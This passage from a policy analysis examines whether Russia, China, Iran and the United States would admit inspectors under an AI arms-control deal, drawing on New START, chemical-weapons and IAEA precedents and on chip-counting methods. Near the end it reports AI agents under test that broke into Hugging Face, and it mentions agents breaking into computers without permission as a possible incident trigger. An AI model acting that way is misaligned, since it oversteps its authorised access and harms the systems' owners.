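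New START dealt with a similar problem by forbidding each side to base its long-range missiles and bombers outside its own territory. An AI agreement could likewise forbid large clusters abroad, or it could allow them and count every chip against its owner. Under the second rule, if Russia refused inspectors, China would have to bring the chips home or be in breach. Under either rule China would carry the obligation, and Russia would not need to sign anything.

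This would not cover chips that Russia bought for itself. It would also be inadequate for an agreement that banned dangerous models, because a finished model can be copied or stolen, and can run on far fewer chips than were needed to train it. Russia also intends to build more AI data centres. On 26 November 2026, President Putin called for public-private partnerships to build them quickly and for large and small nuclear plants to help power them, according to Interfax. An agreement meant to last ten years would therefore need at least a promise from Russia, and probably a list of its large clusters.

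Russia may see less need for a deal on inspecting AI facilities than a country that fears losing the AI race. Before New START expired, Russian deputy foreign minister Sergei Ryabkov was asked whether Russia could keep its nuclear security in an era of AI competition. He replied that Russia's work on nuclear deterrence would ensure its security for decades, according to Reuters' *Russia has nuclear advances for an AI era*. If he believes that, Russia has less to gain from restraining American and Chinese AI. But his answer is weak evidence that he does, because a diplomat could hardly have said no.

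### What Russia has said and how it has voted

Since 2024, Russia has voted against each of the main United Nations General Assembly texts on military AI listed below, usually joined by few other countries. The figures come from two UN records, *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* and *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

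| Subject and date | For | Against | Abstaining | Voting against with Russia |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Military AI, committee vote, 2024 | 165 | 2 | 6 | North Korea |
| Military AI, December 2025 | 167 | 5 | 5 | Burundi, Israel, North Korea, United States |
| Autonomous weapons, December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Belarus, Burundi, Israel, North Korea, United States |
| AI in nuclear command, December 2025 | 118 | 9 | 44 | Argentina, Burundi, Central African Republic, France, Israel, North Korea, United Kingdom, United States |

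The 2024 text on military AI encouraged countries to share knowledge voluntarily and asked the Secretary-General for a report on their views, and the 2025 text arranged informal discussions in Geneva. Neither would have limited anything. Russia opposed even these mild proposals, which suggests that it would resist inspectors from any body that grew out of these talks.

The nuclear vote is weaker evidence about Russia in particular, because the United States, Britain and France also opposed the text. In it, the Assembly demanded that humans keep control of nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. Pravda.ru, a Russian news site that is not always reliable, reports that no nuclear-armed state supported the text and that they objected to its vague language. Citing the *South China Morning Post*, it also reports that Russia, China and the United States discussed an agreement on human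 control of nuclear weapons during the Shenzhen summit. Such a promise might suit all three, partly because nobody could check it from outside, since satellite photographs do not show the software inside a command bunker.

In October 2026 Vasily Nebenzya, Russia's ambassador to the United Nations, told the Security Council that existing international law fully applied to military AI and that he saw no convincing grounds for new preventive limits or bans, according to the newspaper Vzglyad. Oleg Postnikov, who runs the Russian Foreign Ministry's department for non-proliferation and arms control, told Interfax that month that governments could not sensibly discuss new rules until they had agreed on terms, including a definition of "artificial intelligence". He also said that Western proposals for "responsible" military AI would lock in the lead of a few Western countries.

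Postnikov accepted the principle of human control over weapons that use AI, but said that each state should decide what form the control takes and that it need not mean direct operation by a person. This was his most important statement for inspection, because inspectors need a common standard to check against. If Russia can define human control for itself, inspectors could confirm only that it was following its own definition.

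Postnikov also defended talks that operate by consensus, saying they protect every country's interests. In November 2026 governments met in Geneva to decide whether to negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons. Around 100 countries wanted binding rules, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Any one of the 128 members could block such rules, and the conference settled for further work until 2028 on measures that may not be binding. Several formal meetings were cancelled because Russia objected to procedure, according to The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026).

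According to the Ukrainian news agency RBC-Ukraine, diplomats told *The Guardian* that Russia had deliberately wasted time. Russia opposed a binding treaty, but so did the United States, Israel, Britain, France, Germany, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. China, Iran and Ukraine supported a new protocol or were ready to. Ukraine took this position even though it relies heavily on drones in its war with Russia.

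Russia is more open to international rules for civilian AI. In February 2026 the foreign minister, Sergei Lavrov, said that Russia was ready to reach agreements on regulating AI, according to RIA Novosti. On 24 November a committee of the General Assembly approved a Russian resolution supporting the UN's scientific panel and global dialogue on AI, by 79 votes to 57 with 42 abstentions. Brazil, China and India voted for it. The newspaper Kommersant reports that the text left out military uses.

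Russia wants the United Nations to discuss civilian AI and mostly leave military AI alone. Diplomats can write that distinction into a resolution, but inspectors could not apply it in a data centre where a bank and the defence ministry rent the same chips. Russia could choose whether to admit inspectors by declaring the building civilian or military. If a treaty covered only civilian sites, Russia could avoid inspection of any site by finding a military customer for it.

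### Sovereignty and the foreign button

Sputnik's *Russia Will Strive to Ensure That AI Adoption More Widespread* (2026) quotes Putin saying twice in his 26 November speech that Russia must itself set the requirements for the safety, quality and behaviour of its most advanced models. That position is hard to reconcile with letting an outside auditor approve training runs. It is less of an obstacle to an agreement that only counts chips, since Russia could show inspectors how many chips it has and still keep full control over how its models behave.

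Putin also warned against depending on foreign technology. According to TASS's *IN BRIEF*, a summary of the speech, he said Russia must not again let someone abroad push a "button" and stop everything, or let foreigners secretly use the software for their own purposes. Russia experienced such a cutoff in 2022, when Western companies stopped supplying chips, software and services.

Putin's fear is a serious problem for proposals to have AI chips report on their owners. To a Russian official, an American-designed chip that sends messages abroad would look very much like the device he described, and it would be hard to prove that the chip could only report and not switch anything off. Russia might prefer human inspectors, because they leave when the inspection ends.

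An inspector would need to check the chips' serial numbers, which could expose how Russia gets them. Many of Russia's advanced chips come through intermediaries that evade Western sanctions, and a manufacturer can often trace a serial number to the first buyer. A list of 10,000 serial numbers could help the United States find the companies that resold the chips and cut off that supply.

The serial number that would show compliance is also the secret, so this is an unusually direct form of the tradeoff between transparency and security that Coe and Vaynman describe. It is also easier to solve than most. Inspectors could attach their own tamper-proof tags to the chips on the first visit, without reading the serial numbers, and check only the tags after that. But they could not then compare Russia's list with the manufacturer's sales records, which is one of the better ways to find undeclared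 chips. The United States could also offer an amnesty for chips already in Russia, though this would reward people who broke U.S. laws.

An inspection could also reveal weakness. The Jamestown Foundation points to the gap between Putin's demand for "sovereign" AI and Russia's reliance on imported parts. Samuel Bendett, a specialist on the Russian military, says in World Finance's *Russia's other AI war* that Russia has plenty of talented programmers but hardware has been its weakness since the early Cold War. The British Admiralty and Khrushchev both resisted inspectors who might have found them weaker than they claimed. The Kremlin talks about national AI models and might likewise not want foreigners to learn how few chips it has to train them.

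### Whether the war or the intrusion ended inspections

Russia's behaviour in 2022 and 2023 supports two predictions. If nuclear inspections ended because of the war in Ukraine, they could return when relations improve, and AI inspections might be possible too. If Russia had come to object to having foreign inspectors at all, peace would do little to make it accept either kind of inspection.

The timing supports the view that Russia refused inspections because of the war in Ukraine. Russia received American inspectors for nine years under New START, and kept receiving them after it annexed Crimea in 2014 and the United States imposed sanctions. It refused them only after it had invaded Ukraine and the United States had begun arming Ukraine. American intelligence analysts judged at the time that Russia probably refused out of frustration over this support. Russia also refused to attend the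 treaty's consultative commission, which did not conduct inspections, and this too suggests that the war was the reason.

Russia's later offer gives some support to the view that it objects to inspections even in peacetime. In September 2025 Putin proposed keeping the numerical limits for a year, without inspections or data exchanges. If he had wanted inspectors back once tensions eased, he could have offered more. But the war was still going on, and a government that objected to inspections only in wartime would likely have made the same offer. The offer therefore doesn't show what Russia would do in peacetime.

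Two other treaties are more helpful, because Russia accepted or kept some verification under each. It joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997 and declared about 40,000 tonnes of chemical weapons, the largest stockpile in the world. Inspectors from the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, the treaty's inspectorate, watched Russia destroy them, and in September 2017 the organisation confirmed that the declared stock was gone. Russia, the United States and Libya had all missed an extended deadline of April 2012, according to the United Nations' *Threat of Mass-Destruction Weapons in Space, New Technology in Military Domain*.

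The inspectors therefore kept working in Russia for more than three years after the annexation of Crimea, while relations with the West were very bad. They came from an international body in which Russia had a vote, and the United States was destroying its own stock under the same rules. But this was about the easiest inspection a military power can accept. Russia had decided to get rid of the weapons, whereas it wants to keep its working data centres. Foreign governments helped pay for the destruction, and an inspector watching workers drain old shells learned little about how Russia would fight.

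The chemical case also shows that inspecting declared stocks reveals little about anything else. In 2024 the General Assembly condemned the use of a toxic chemical against the opposition leader Alexei Navalny in Russia, and of chemical weapons in Britain and elsewhere. Russia, which denies responsibility for such attacks, voted against the text. Even if Russia opened every declared data centre, other countries would still need their own intelligence to look for undeclared ones.

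The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty is the closest thing to an experiment, because Russia changed its position on it during the war. In November 2023 Russia revoked its ratification, saying it was matching the United States, which had signed the treaty in 1996 but never ratified it. Russia remained a signatory, and it continued to run the monitoring stations on its territory and share their data through the treaty organisation in Vienna.

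Russia kept its nuclear-test monitoring stations running after it stopped New START's data exchanges in 2023, which suggests that anger over Ukraine does not fully explain which monitoring it rejects. The stations were easier to keep because Russian staff operate them and the instruments detect explosions around the world without revealing anything about a nearby missile base. Stations in other countries would probably detect a Russian test anyway, and Russia receives their data. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty allows on-site inspections only once it is in force, so Russia could support the stations without having to admit inspectors.

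The stations are some evidence that Russia cares how intrusive monitoring is, though it accepted even resident foreign inspectors at a military site for the chemical weapons inspections. The war in Ukraine does not fully explain Russia's resistance to inspections, because Russia also stopped admitting inspectors under the conventional forces treaty in 2007, when it was not at war with anyone NATO was arming. By then it had decided that the treaty was unfair. It also left the Open Skies Treaty in 2021, after losing the right to fly over the United States.

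Russia seems most willing to accept foreign inspections when the other side accepts the same inspections and when the inspectors learn little that would help a current enemy. The war in Ukraine made the second condition very hard to meet. Peace would make it easier to meet but would not guarantee that the other side accepts the same inspections. The first years of peace might not change much, because Russian generals would still be planning for another war with a Western-armed Ukraine.

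### The old objections at a data centre

Russia's complaint about equal access might matter less to Moscow than to Washington. Suppose each side could make ten visits a year, and Russia had three large clusters while the United States had a hundred. Russian inspectors would see an average American cluster once every ten years, while Americans would visit each Russian one more than three times a year. Russia might happily accept this apparently unfair arrangement, because a Russian visit to a leading American laboratory's data centre could be far more valuable than an American visit to Sber's. American companies would then ask for more covers over equipment and shorter visits.

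Russia would have a stronger complaint if a deal between the United States and China sent inspectors to Siberia and gave Russia nothing in return. Lavrov told the General Assembly in September 2026 that he opposed making AI rules in closed groups that leave some countries out, according to the Russian site Life.ru. Russia left the Open Skies Treaty over lost reciprocity, so it would be unlikely to accept such a deal.

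The travel problems Russia complained about in August 2022, closed airspace and visas, are easier to deal with. Negotiators could name several routes in advance, require visas that stay valid for years, and state that a third country's airspace closure does not excuse the host. They could also reduce the number of journeys by stationing inspectors near a site, as the Americans did at Votkinsk. Inspectors from China could fly directly to Russia. A government that wanted to block inspections could still look for an excuse, but these measures would make one harder to find.

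Russia would almost certainly link an AI agreement to other disputes, most obviously sanctions on chips. The Foreign Ministry said in July 2026 that Russia rejects attempts to use sanctions to stop countries developing their own AI models, according to RIA Novosti. Deputy foreign minister Alexander Alimov made a similar complaint in October, in Sputnik's *Russia Concerned About US Renaming AI to 'Super Intelligence'* (2026). He said that "illegitimate unilateral sanctions" were becoming normal, and objected to the American government's renaming of AI as part of a drive for dominance.

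That link could help, because it gives the other side something to trade. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty promises peaceful nuclear technology to countries that give up nuclear weapons and accept safeguards. A similar AI bargain could let Russia legally buy a limited number of chips if it put them in buildings that inspectors could visit. Russia would get more reliable chips than its middlemen can supply, and other countries would know where those chips were. American officials would dislike selling chips to a country that has built military AI on Western hardware, and inspectors would have to show convincingly that the new chips were not being used for the same purpose. I don't expect such a deal while the war continues.

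The objection about targeting that Russia raised in 2023 over its bomber bases has since become stronger. During the 2026 war with Iran, Amazon reported drone damage to its data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, so governments can no longer assume that an enemy will spare data centres.

An attacker can find a large data centre without an inspector's help, because it stays in one place and gives off a lot of heat. But an inspector walking through it could see where the transformers, cooling pumps and backup generators are, and which of them have no spare. That could help an attacker cause a longer shutdown, since repairing a few transformers can take longer than replacing a roof. The inspector might also learn whether the army uses the building, which could determine whether it is worth attacking.

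Putin's plan to connect new data centres directly to existing power stations would make this worse. Kiselev mentions that Russian energy companies are already spending their own money on air defences. An inspector sent to count chips at such a site might have to drive past the power station's turbines and the guns protecting them. Taking the inspector along a fixed route in a closed vehicle would hide most of this, and the host could put screens around the transformers. Keeping declared clusters away from power stations would be much simpler, but Russia would lose the direct connection to power, which is one of the advantages it hopes to offer.

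### When Russia might accept

Russia seems most likely to accept inspection of Chinese-owned chips in a Siberian data centre built for foreign customers. Kirill Dmitriev, Putin's envoy for foreign investment, claims that Chinese and even American colleagues are interested in joint data-centre projects, according to Defence24's *Russia aims to become an AI superpower*. A customer that had to account for its chips could make inspection a condition of the lease, so Russia would lose business by refusing. The data centre could be separate from the army and the nearest power station, and inspectors would have no reason to look at any Russian chips.

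The nationality of the inspectors would be harder to settle. Russia would probably accept Chinese inspectors, but the United States would not rely on China to check Chinese chips. American inspectors would reassure the United States but alarm Russia. A mixed team, or one from a UN body in which Russia had a vote, would fit Lavrov's demand for a central UN role and Russia's experience with the chemical inspectors. The team would also need some Americans, or at least people whose judgment American senators would trust.

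Russia would need much more before it accepted inspection of its own large clusters. The United States and China would have to open theirs on the same terms, and Russia would want legal access to chips. The fighting in Ukraine would probably have to end first. Talks between Russia, Ukraine and the United States resumed in November 2026 after a nine-month break, but even after a ceasefire, Russian officials would worry about what inspectors might pass to Kyiv. Russia would also be more likely to agree if inspectors only counted tagged chips, since a demand to examine the models would conflict with Putin's statements about Russia setting its own rules.

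Russia would be least likely to admit American inspectors to a computing cluster if its army was using the cluster while the United States was supplying weapons to Ukraine. It would probably also refuse if the first visit required it to hand over serial numbers or install chips that send data abroad. Better instruments might solve the serial-number problem within a year or two. They would not resolve Russia's objection to inspections of sites its army uses, and Russia could create that obstacle at any site by stationing a few officers there.

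## What China, Iran and the United States may conclude about inspection

There is little direct evidence that New START changed any other government's view of inspection. Officials seldom cite other countries' treaties when they refuse inspections, and China, Iran and the United States each have their own experience of inspectors. Analysts do draw a connection. An article in War on the Rocks (2026), an American defence policy magazine, cites New START's expiry in arguing that great powers have little interest in new arms control.

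In 2023 Russia complained that the United States wanted to inspect bomber bases that Ukraine was attacking. In November 2026 Russia and China backed a similar complaint from Iran.

### Iran after the strikes

Under a 2015 deal, Iran gave the IAEA unusually wide access, including the right to ask for visits to sites Iran had not declared. The United States left the deal in 2018. In February 2021 Iran withdrew the extra access, under a law its parliament had passed after the assassination of the nuclear scientist Mohsen Fakhrizadeh. Inspectors could still enter the declared enrichment plants, but Iran kept the recordings from some of the agency's cameras. In June 2022 it removed 27 of the cameras, and the IAEA lost track of how many centrifuges Iran was making.

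Israel and the United States bombed Iran's main enrichment sites in June 2025, while those sites were under IAEA safeguards. The agency withdrew its inspectors for their safety, and in July Iran enacted a law suspending cooperation, according to Vesti Kavkaza's *Moscow, Tehran, Beijing name condition for IAEA operations resumption in Iran*. But by November inspectors had returned to many of the facilities the strikes had missed, the agency's director general, Rafael Grossi, told its board (IAEA, 2025). They had not returned to the bombed sites. A second war began on 28 February 2026, and strikes hit nuclear facilities again, according to Al-Monitor's *UN nuclear watchdog chief urges Iran to grant access* (2026).

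In June 2026 Grossi expected his inspectors to reach the enrichment sites under an interim agreement between Iran and the United States, according to *IAEA Chief Says Inspections Of Iran Nuclear Sites Will Resume* (Pandey, 2026). Two months later Iran's atomic energy chief, Mohammad Eslami, ruled out visits to damaged sites until there was an approved protocol for wartime inspections, according to Press TV's *Iran blocks IAEA inspections of attacked nuclear sites until new protocol established* (2026). His request was reasonable, because ordinary procedures assume an intact building that matches its floor plan. But it also let Iran decide how long the inspectors would wait, much as Russia did in August 2022 when it wanted terms settled before anyone travelled.

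By November Iran had told the IAEA that inspections could not resume until the American military threat was gone, according to JNS's *IAEA chief says Iran hasn’t disclosed information on nuclear material* (2026). JNS also reports that inspectors had visited Iran only once since the June 2025 strikes, at the Bushehr power station in September 2026. Grossi's November 2025 statement contradicts that count, but Bushehr may have been the only visit since the second war began.

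The IAEA last estimated Iran's most highly enriched uranium at 440.9 kilograms, enough for about ten bombs if Iran enriched it further. That estimate is for 13 June 2025, and the agency can't establish how much there is now or where it is, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026). The attackers damaged Iran's enrichment plants but also lost the best independent source of information about what the plants had produced.

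Iranian officials have linked inspection to targeting. Reza Najafi, Iran's ambassador in Vienna, told the IAEA board that Iran would not accept being bombed while others demanded detailed information about its materials and sites, according to Mehr News Agency's *Iran rules out IAEA inspection amid continued US threats*. His mission claimed in a statement carried by Mehr's Arabic service that information the agency collected would certainly be used for more attacks. Najafi also mentioned American rewards for information about Iran's nuclear scientists and sites, according to Al-Ahed News' *Iran Rejects Unrestricted Nuclear Inspections Amid Attack Threats*. He said Iran would judge each request separately and reconsider which inspectors to admit.

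Nobody has publicly proved that inspectors passed targets to Iran's attackers. The attackers hardly needed inspectors to find the main plants, whose locations had been public for years, and Israel had stolen much of Iran's nuclear archive in 2018. Iran's fear that inspections would help a future attack is more convincing. The missing uranium fits in containers that a lorry can carry. To account for it, inspectors would have to record its location, which is what an attacker would most like to know. Coe and Vaynman's tradeoff is rarely this stark, and covering equipment or shortening visits would do little to ease it.

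In a statement that Russia's delegation read to the board, Russia, China and Iran said that inspections could resume only once hostilities had ended, all threats of renewed attack had been removed and Iran had received convincing guarantees. Press TV's *Iran, China, and Russia say resumption of IAEA verification hinges on end* (2026) reports that they called the circumstances exceptional, so they were not announcing a general rule. Any claim that China would apply the same condition to its own data centres during a crisis over Taiwan is an inference. The precedent is still worrying. No government can guarantee that a threat will never return, so a host that insisted on these terms could keep inspectors out indefinitely.

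A government watching Iran could conclude that admitting inspectors does not protect a site from attack. To address this, the parties to an AI agreement could ban attacks on the facilities it covers. India and Pakistan signed such an agreement about their nuclear installations in 1988, and they have exchanged lists of them every January since 1992, through several military crises. Neither country inspects the other's sites, so the agreement shows only that enemies will sometimes disclose the locations of sensitive sites in return for a promise not to attack them.

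### What China has refused and accepted

Chinese officials refuse to negotiate limits on China's nuclear weapons until the countries with the largest arsenals have made deep cuts. SIPRI estimated that China had about 600 warheads at the start of 2025, against about 3,700 in the American military stockpile. Chinese officials also argue that openness about intentions, such as China's 1964 pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, matters more than openness about numbers. In July 2024 China, like Russia, made nuclear talks depend on a wider dispute when it suspended arms control talks with the United States because of American arms sales to Taiwan.

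Analysts usually add a military reason, which is that a small force depends more on concealment. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an attacker has enough weapons to destroy 90 percent of the mobile missiles it can locate and none of the others. If it can locate half of a force of 100, 55 survive. If inspections and declarations help it locate 90 percent, only 19 survive. A country with 400 missiles would still have 76 left after the same loss of secrecy, more than the smaller country had when half its force was hidden. A rule that treats both sides equally can therefore hurt the smaller one more. The argument will weaken if China's arsenal keeps growing, though that may not make its government more open.

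China has accepted international inspections under another treaty, the Chemical Weapons Convention, which it joined as an original member in 1997. Inspectors have made hundreds of visits there, many of them to commercial chemical plants. The convention also benefits China because it requires Japan to destroy, under international inspection, the large numbers of chemical shells that the Japanese army abandoned in China in 1945.

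In the 1996 negotiations on the Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, the United States wanted a simple majority of the treaty's 51-member executive council to be able to order an on-site inspection, while China wanted to require two-thirds. They settled on 30 votes, just under three-fifths. China accepted that inspectors might come to its territory but was determined to make inspections hard to order, and it would probably bargain over the same point in an AI treaty.

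Chinese leaders have talked about communication on AI and human control of it. At his meeting with President Trump in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, President Xi Jinping called for the two countries to guard against AI's safety risks together and always keep AI under human control, according to Global Times' *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-US relations* (2026). A government can hold that position without accepting inspections of its data centres.

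Inspectors who counted China's chips would also collect evidence of how well American export controls work. Three days before the Shenzhen meeting, the U.S. Commerce Department tightened its rules to stop Chinese firms from renting advanced American chips in other countries' data centres. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 20 November that China was probably "many years behind" in making its own, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. An inspection would help the United States find out whether he was right and which of its controls were failing. China would therefore have good reason to ask for relief from the controls before it let anyone count its chips, and Russia would probably ask for the same.

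### The Super Intelligence Dialogue

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to keep talking about AI. *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the White House announced a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" that would meet by November. "Super intelligence" is the Trump administration's preferred name for AI. The two governments also agreed to set up a channel for telling each other about AI incidents. War on the Rocks points out that neither arrangement includes verification or enforcement.

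The channel still needs a definition of an incident. The Tribune's *AI rules cannot be a US-China duopoly* (2026), an opinion article from India, compares the channel to a telephone that nobody knows when to pick up. In VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, Paul Triolo, a consultant on Chinese technology policy, says each government would first need a system at home that made its large AI companies report serious incidents. The two governments would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before one tells the other, and they would probably need technical staff to run the channel. Triolo suggests that one trigger could be an AI agent breaking into computers in either country without anyone's permission.

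An AI incident may happen inside one company, where a rival government can't see it, whereas governments can usually detect each other's missile launches. China would know about an incident at an American company only if the company told Washington and Washington told Beijing, and the same would be true in reverse.

In November, Bessent told an American group on US-China relations that work on the dialogue had begun. He expected the two countries to share good practices for testing advanced models before release, according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Neither government appears to have announced a separate session that month, so the presidents' meeting in Shenzhen may have served as the promised exchange.

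According to Bessent, Trump and Xi agreed at their meeting that no major military operation should begin without a person involved. TechRadar's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* notes that neither government has explained how anyone would monitor compliance, and that they still have to decide what counts as a major operation. Trump told reporters that he and Xi would also "do some joint guardrails" on AI, but WGCU's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) reports that he gave no details.

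The exchange on testing may be the most useful part for inspection, because two governments that compare their tests might eventually agree on a standard inspectors could apply.

### The United States as a host

American governments have often been more willing to send inspectors abroad than to accept them at home. During the INF negotiations, the United States proposed short-notice inspections of any suspect site. In 1987 the Soviet Union unexpectedly indicated that it might agree. American intelligence agencies and arms manufacturers then had to consider Soviet officials inspecting their buildings, and the United States narrowed its proposal to a list of declared sites.

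The Biological Weapons Convention bans germ weapons but has no inspectors. In July 2001 the United States rejected a verification protocol for it after six years of negotiations with other governments. The American negotiator, Donald Mahley, said the protocol would not catch cheats and would put national security and confidential business information at risk.

Both objections can be true at once in biology. A small laboratory can hide a weapons programme or clean it up within hours, so a visit may find nothing. At a drug company, the same visitor might learn about a production process worth billions of dollars. In Coe and Vaynman's terms, the least inspection that would detect cheating was more than the host could tolerate. Mahley did not mention the secret US biological defence projects that the *New York Times* revealed that September. Analysts have inferred that the United States wanted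 to protect them.

American drug companies had opposed routine visits, but American chemical companies had lobbied the Senate to approve the Chemical Weapons Convention four years earlier. The chemical companies were more used to outside regulators. They also expected to lose hundreds of millions of dollars a year in exports if the United States stayed out, because the convention restricts trade in certain chemicals with countries that have not joined.

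AI companies might oppose inspections, as the drug makers did, or support them, as the chemical companies did. The closer inspectors came to models and training records, the more reason AI companies would have to object. An agreement that restricted chip sales to non-members could give them a motive to support it.

Congress might demand that an AI inspection agreement include limits like those in the 1998 US law that implements the Chemical Weapons Convention. That law lets the president refuse an inspection that may threaten national security, forbids inspectors to send samples to laboratories abroad, and requires the government to get a warrant if a plant's owner refuses entry. A similar AI law would let the president keep inspectors out of any data centre used by the Pentagon and forbid them to send activity logs abroad. If China claimed the same exemptions, as it fairly could, neither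 country would be able to inspect the sites that worried it most.

In the remarks WGCU reports, Trump did not say whether he would admit foreign inspectors as part of his joint guardrails. He said in the same appearance that he would not allow American companies to build data centres outside the United States. If he does this, more of America's computing power will be on American soil, and an inspectorate will have fewer American-owned clusters abroad to practise on. The United States has left the Open Skies Treaty, and in 2023 it closed its nuclear bases to Russian inspectors in response to Russia's refusal. A Chinese official could reasonably doubt that an American promise of access would survive a change of president.

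### Whether a rival would cheat or quit

Dodge and Hochberg (2026) make the most forceful case for the sceptics in *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake*, from the National Institute for Public Policy. They expect an AI treaty to bind only the United States, because American courts would enforce it against American companies while the Chinese Communist Party would make sure that nobody enforced it in China. They also argue that a country that keeps working on forbidden systems learns more about them than one that stops, so the United States would lose knowledge as well as time by complying.

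After signing the Biological Weapons Convention in 1972, the Soviet Union secretly ran the largest germ weapons programme in the world, although the United States had already ended its own. Russia's conduct since 2022 shows that a country can also escape inspection without cheating, by refusing to be inspected, and keep whatever benefits it has already received.

The Biological Weapons Convention had no inspectors, so its failure is a better argument against unverified promises than against inspection. The difference between the American and Chinese legal systems may even make inspection more valuable to the United States, because journalists, courts and employees would expose many American violations without inspectors, while the United States has few such sources in China. Dodge and Hochberg argue that effective verification is impossible because companies keep their models secret, but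 a limit on chips would depend less on seeing the models.

Their other main example, Germany after the First World War, also supports the sceptics less than it seems to. They write that the victors knew Germany was breaking the Versailles Treaty but lacked the will to respond. In that case, monitoring worked and enforcement failed, so neither improving inspection nor abandoning it would have changed much.

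Dodge and Hochberg also argue that China wants AI arms control because it is behind and would like to slow the leader down. Yet China refuses limits on nuclear weapons, where it is also behind. These positions are compatible because a limit can either preserve a gap or narrow it. Suppose the United States had ten million advanced chips and China had two million. A freeze would preserve the American lead, so China would probably reject it. An equal cap of three million would let China grow by half but make the United States give up 70 percent of its chips, so the United States would reject it. The two sides would have to settle this dispute before they could take up the question of inspectors, and the talks could fail even if neither side planned to cheat.

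Dodge and Hochberg prefer a policy of denying China and its allies chips, tools and expertise, which requires neither inspectors nor those countries' cooperation. But it gives the United States no right to see what China does with the chips it has or makes for itself. Trump acknowledged in November that China would make chips if America did not sell them.

### Whether to start with confidence-building

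A War on the Rocks article recommends a more modest start with confidence-building measures, which are voluntary steps, such as hotlines and notices, that reduce the risk of war by misunderstanding. According to the article, the United States and China are likely to resist real limits while both are unsure what AI will be able to do. But neither wants a faulty AI warning to start a war, and they can act on that without agreeing about anything else.

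Such measures can grow, as they did during the Cold War. The hotline of 1963 led eventually to the Nuclear Risk Reduction Centers, which the United States and the Soviet Union agreed to set up in 1987. The centres then carried notifications that inspectors relied on under the INF Treaty and, later, New START. But the move from hotline to centres took 24 years, and it came only after Moscow had changed its mind about inspection for other reasons.

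The article says a government can easily abandon such measures, and it cites Russia's decision in 2023 to stop sharing information under the Vienna Document. According to VOA, Chris McGuire, a former American security official, told a panel that the September results may already be close to the most the present relationship allows. If he is right, only confidence-building is possible for now. The danger is that politicians come to treat a hotline as a substitute for verification, when it carries only what the sender decides to report.

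### The case for a verifiable deal

Supporters of a verifiable deal can cite the Chemical Weapons Convention, under which both the United States and China already let international inspectors into private companies. At plants that make ordinary industrial chemicals, inspectors give five days' notice and normally stay no more than a day. They check that the plant is not making banned substances, and the company can withhold information unrelated to that check. These inspections are closer to inspecting a data centre than New START inspections are, because the host is a business with trade secrets and its product is legal.

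The ban on chemical weapons does not require a country to accept more than 20 visits a year to its lower-risk plants. If a country had declared 1,000 of these plants, inspectors making 20 visits a year would reach each one about once every fifty years. There are far fewer large AI clusters. If a country had 50 above the agreed size, the same number of visits would reach each one every two and a half years on average. A limit on chips in large clusters could therefore be easier to check than the chemical weapons ban, provided that governments accepted the visits and had some means of finding undeclared sites.

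In September 2026 a group of leaders called for an international body that might do this work. *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models*, launched alongside the United Nations General Assembly, had 22 initial signatories, from 20 countries and the European Union. According to The Tribune, they asked the UN to consider a body, modelled loosely on the IAEA, that could set standards, verify compliance and call governments together when AI systems crossed dangerous thresholds. They also wanted companies to publish safety protocols, with mandatory testing and outside review, and governments to report serious incidents to one another. They cited an incident in July in which AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models.

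The leaders of Germany, Canada, Australia, Kenya, Kazakhstan, Singapore and the United Arab Emirates were among those who signed the call. The leaders of the United States, China, India, Japan, South Korea and the United Kingdom did not. Not signing is weak evidence of what a government thinks about inspectors, because the call covered much else. The Tribune suggests that India wanted to keep its options open, and India has long argued that AI rules must not make the gap between leading countries and the rest permanent.

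A UN body without the United States and China could not inspect the companies that train most of the leading models. It could still test inspection procedures in countries that volunteered. Germany or Singapore, for instance, could let a team count chips in a commercial data centre and then publish what the visit cost, what kinds of information the operator wanted to keep secret and how many errors the team made. The results would not persuade a hostile government to accept inspections, but a willing government could start from tested procedures instead of a draft.
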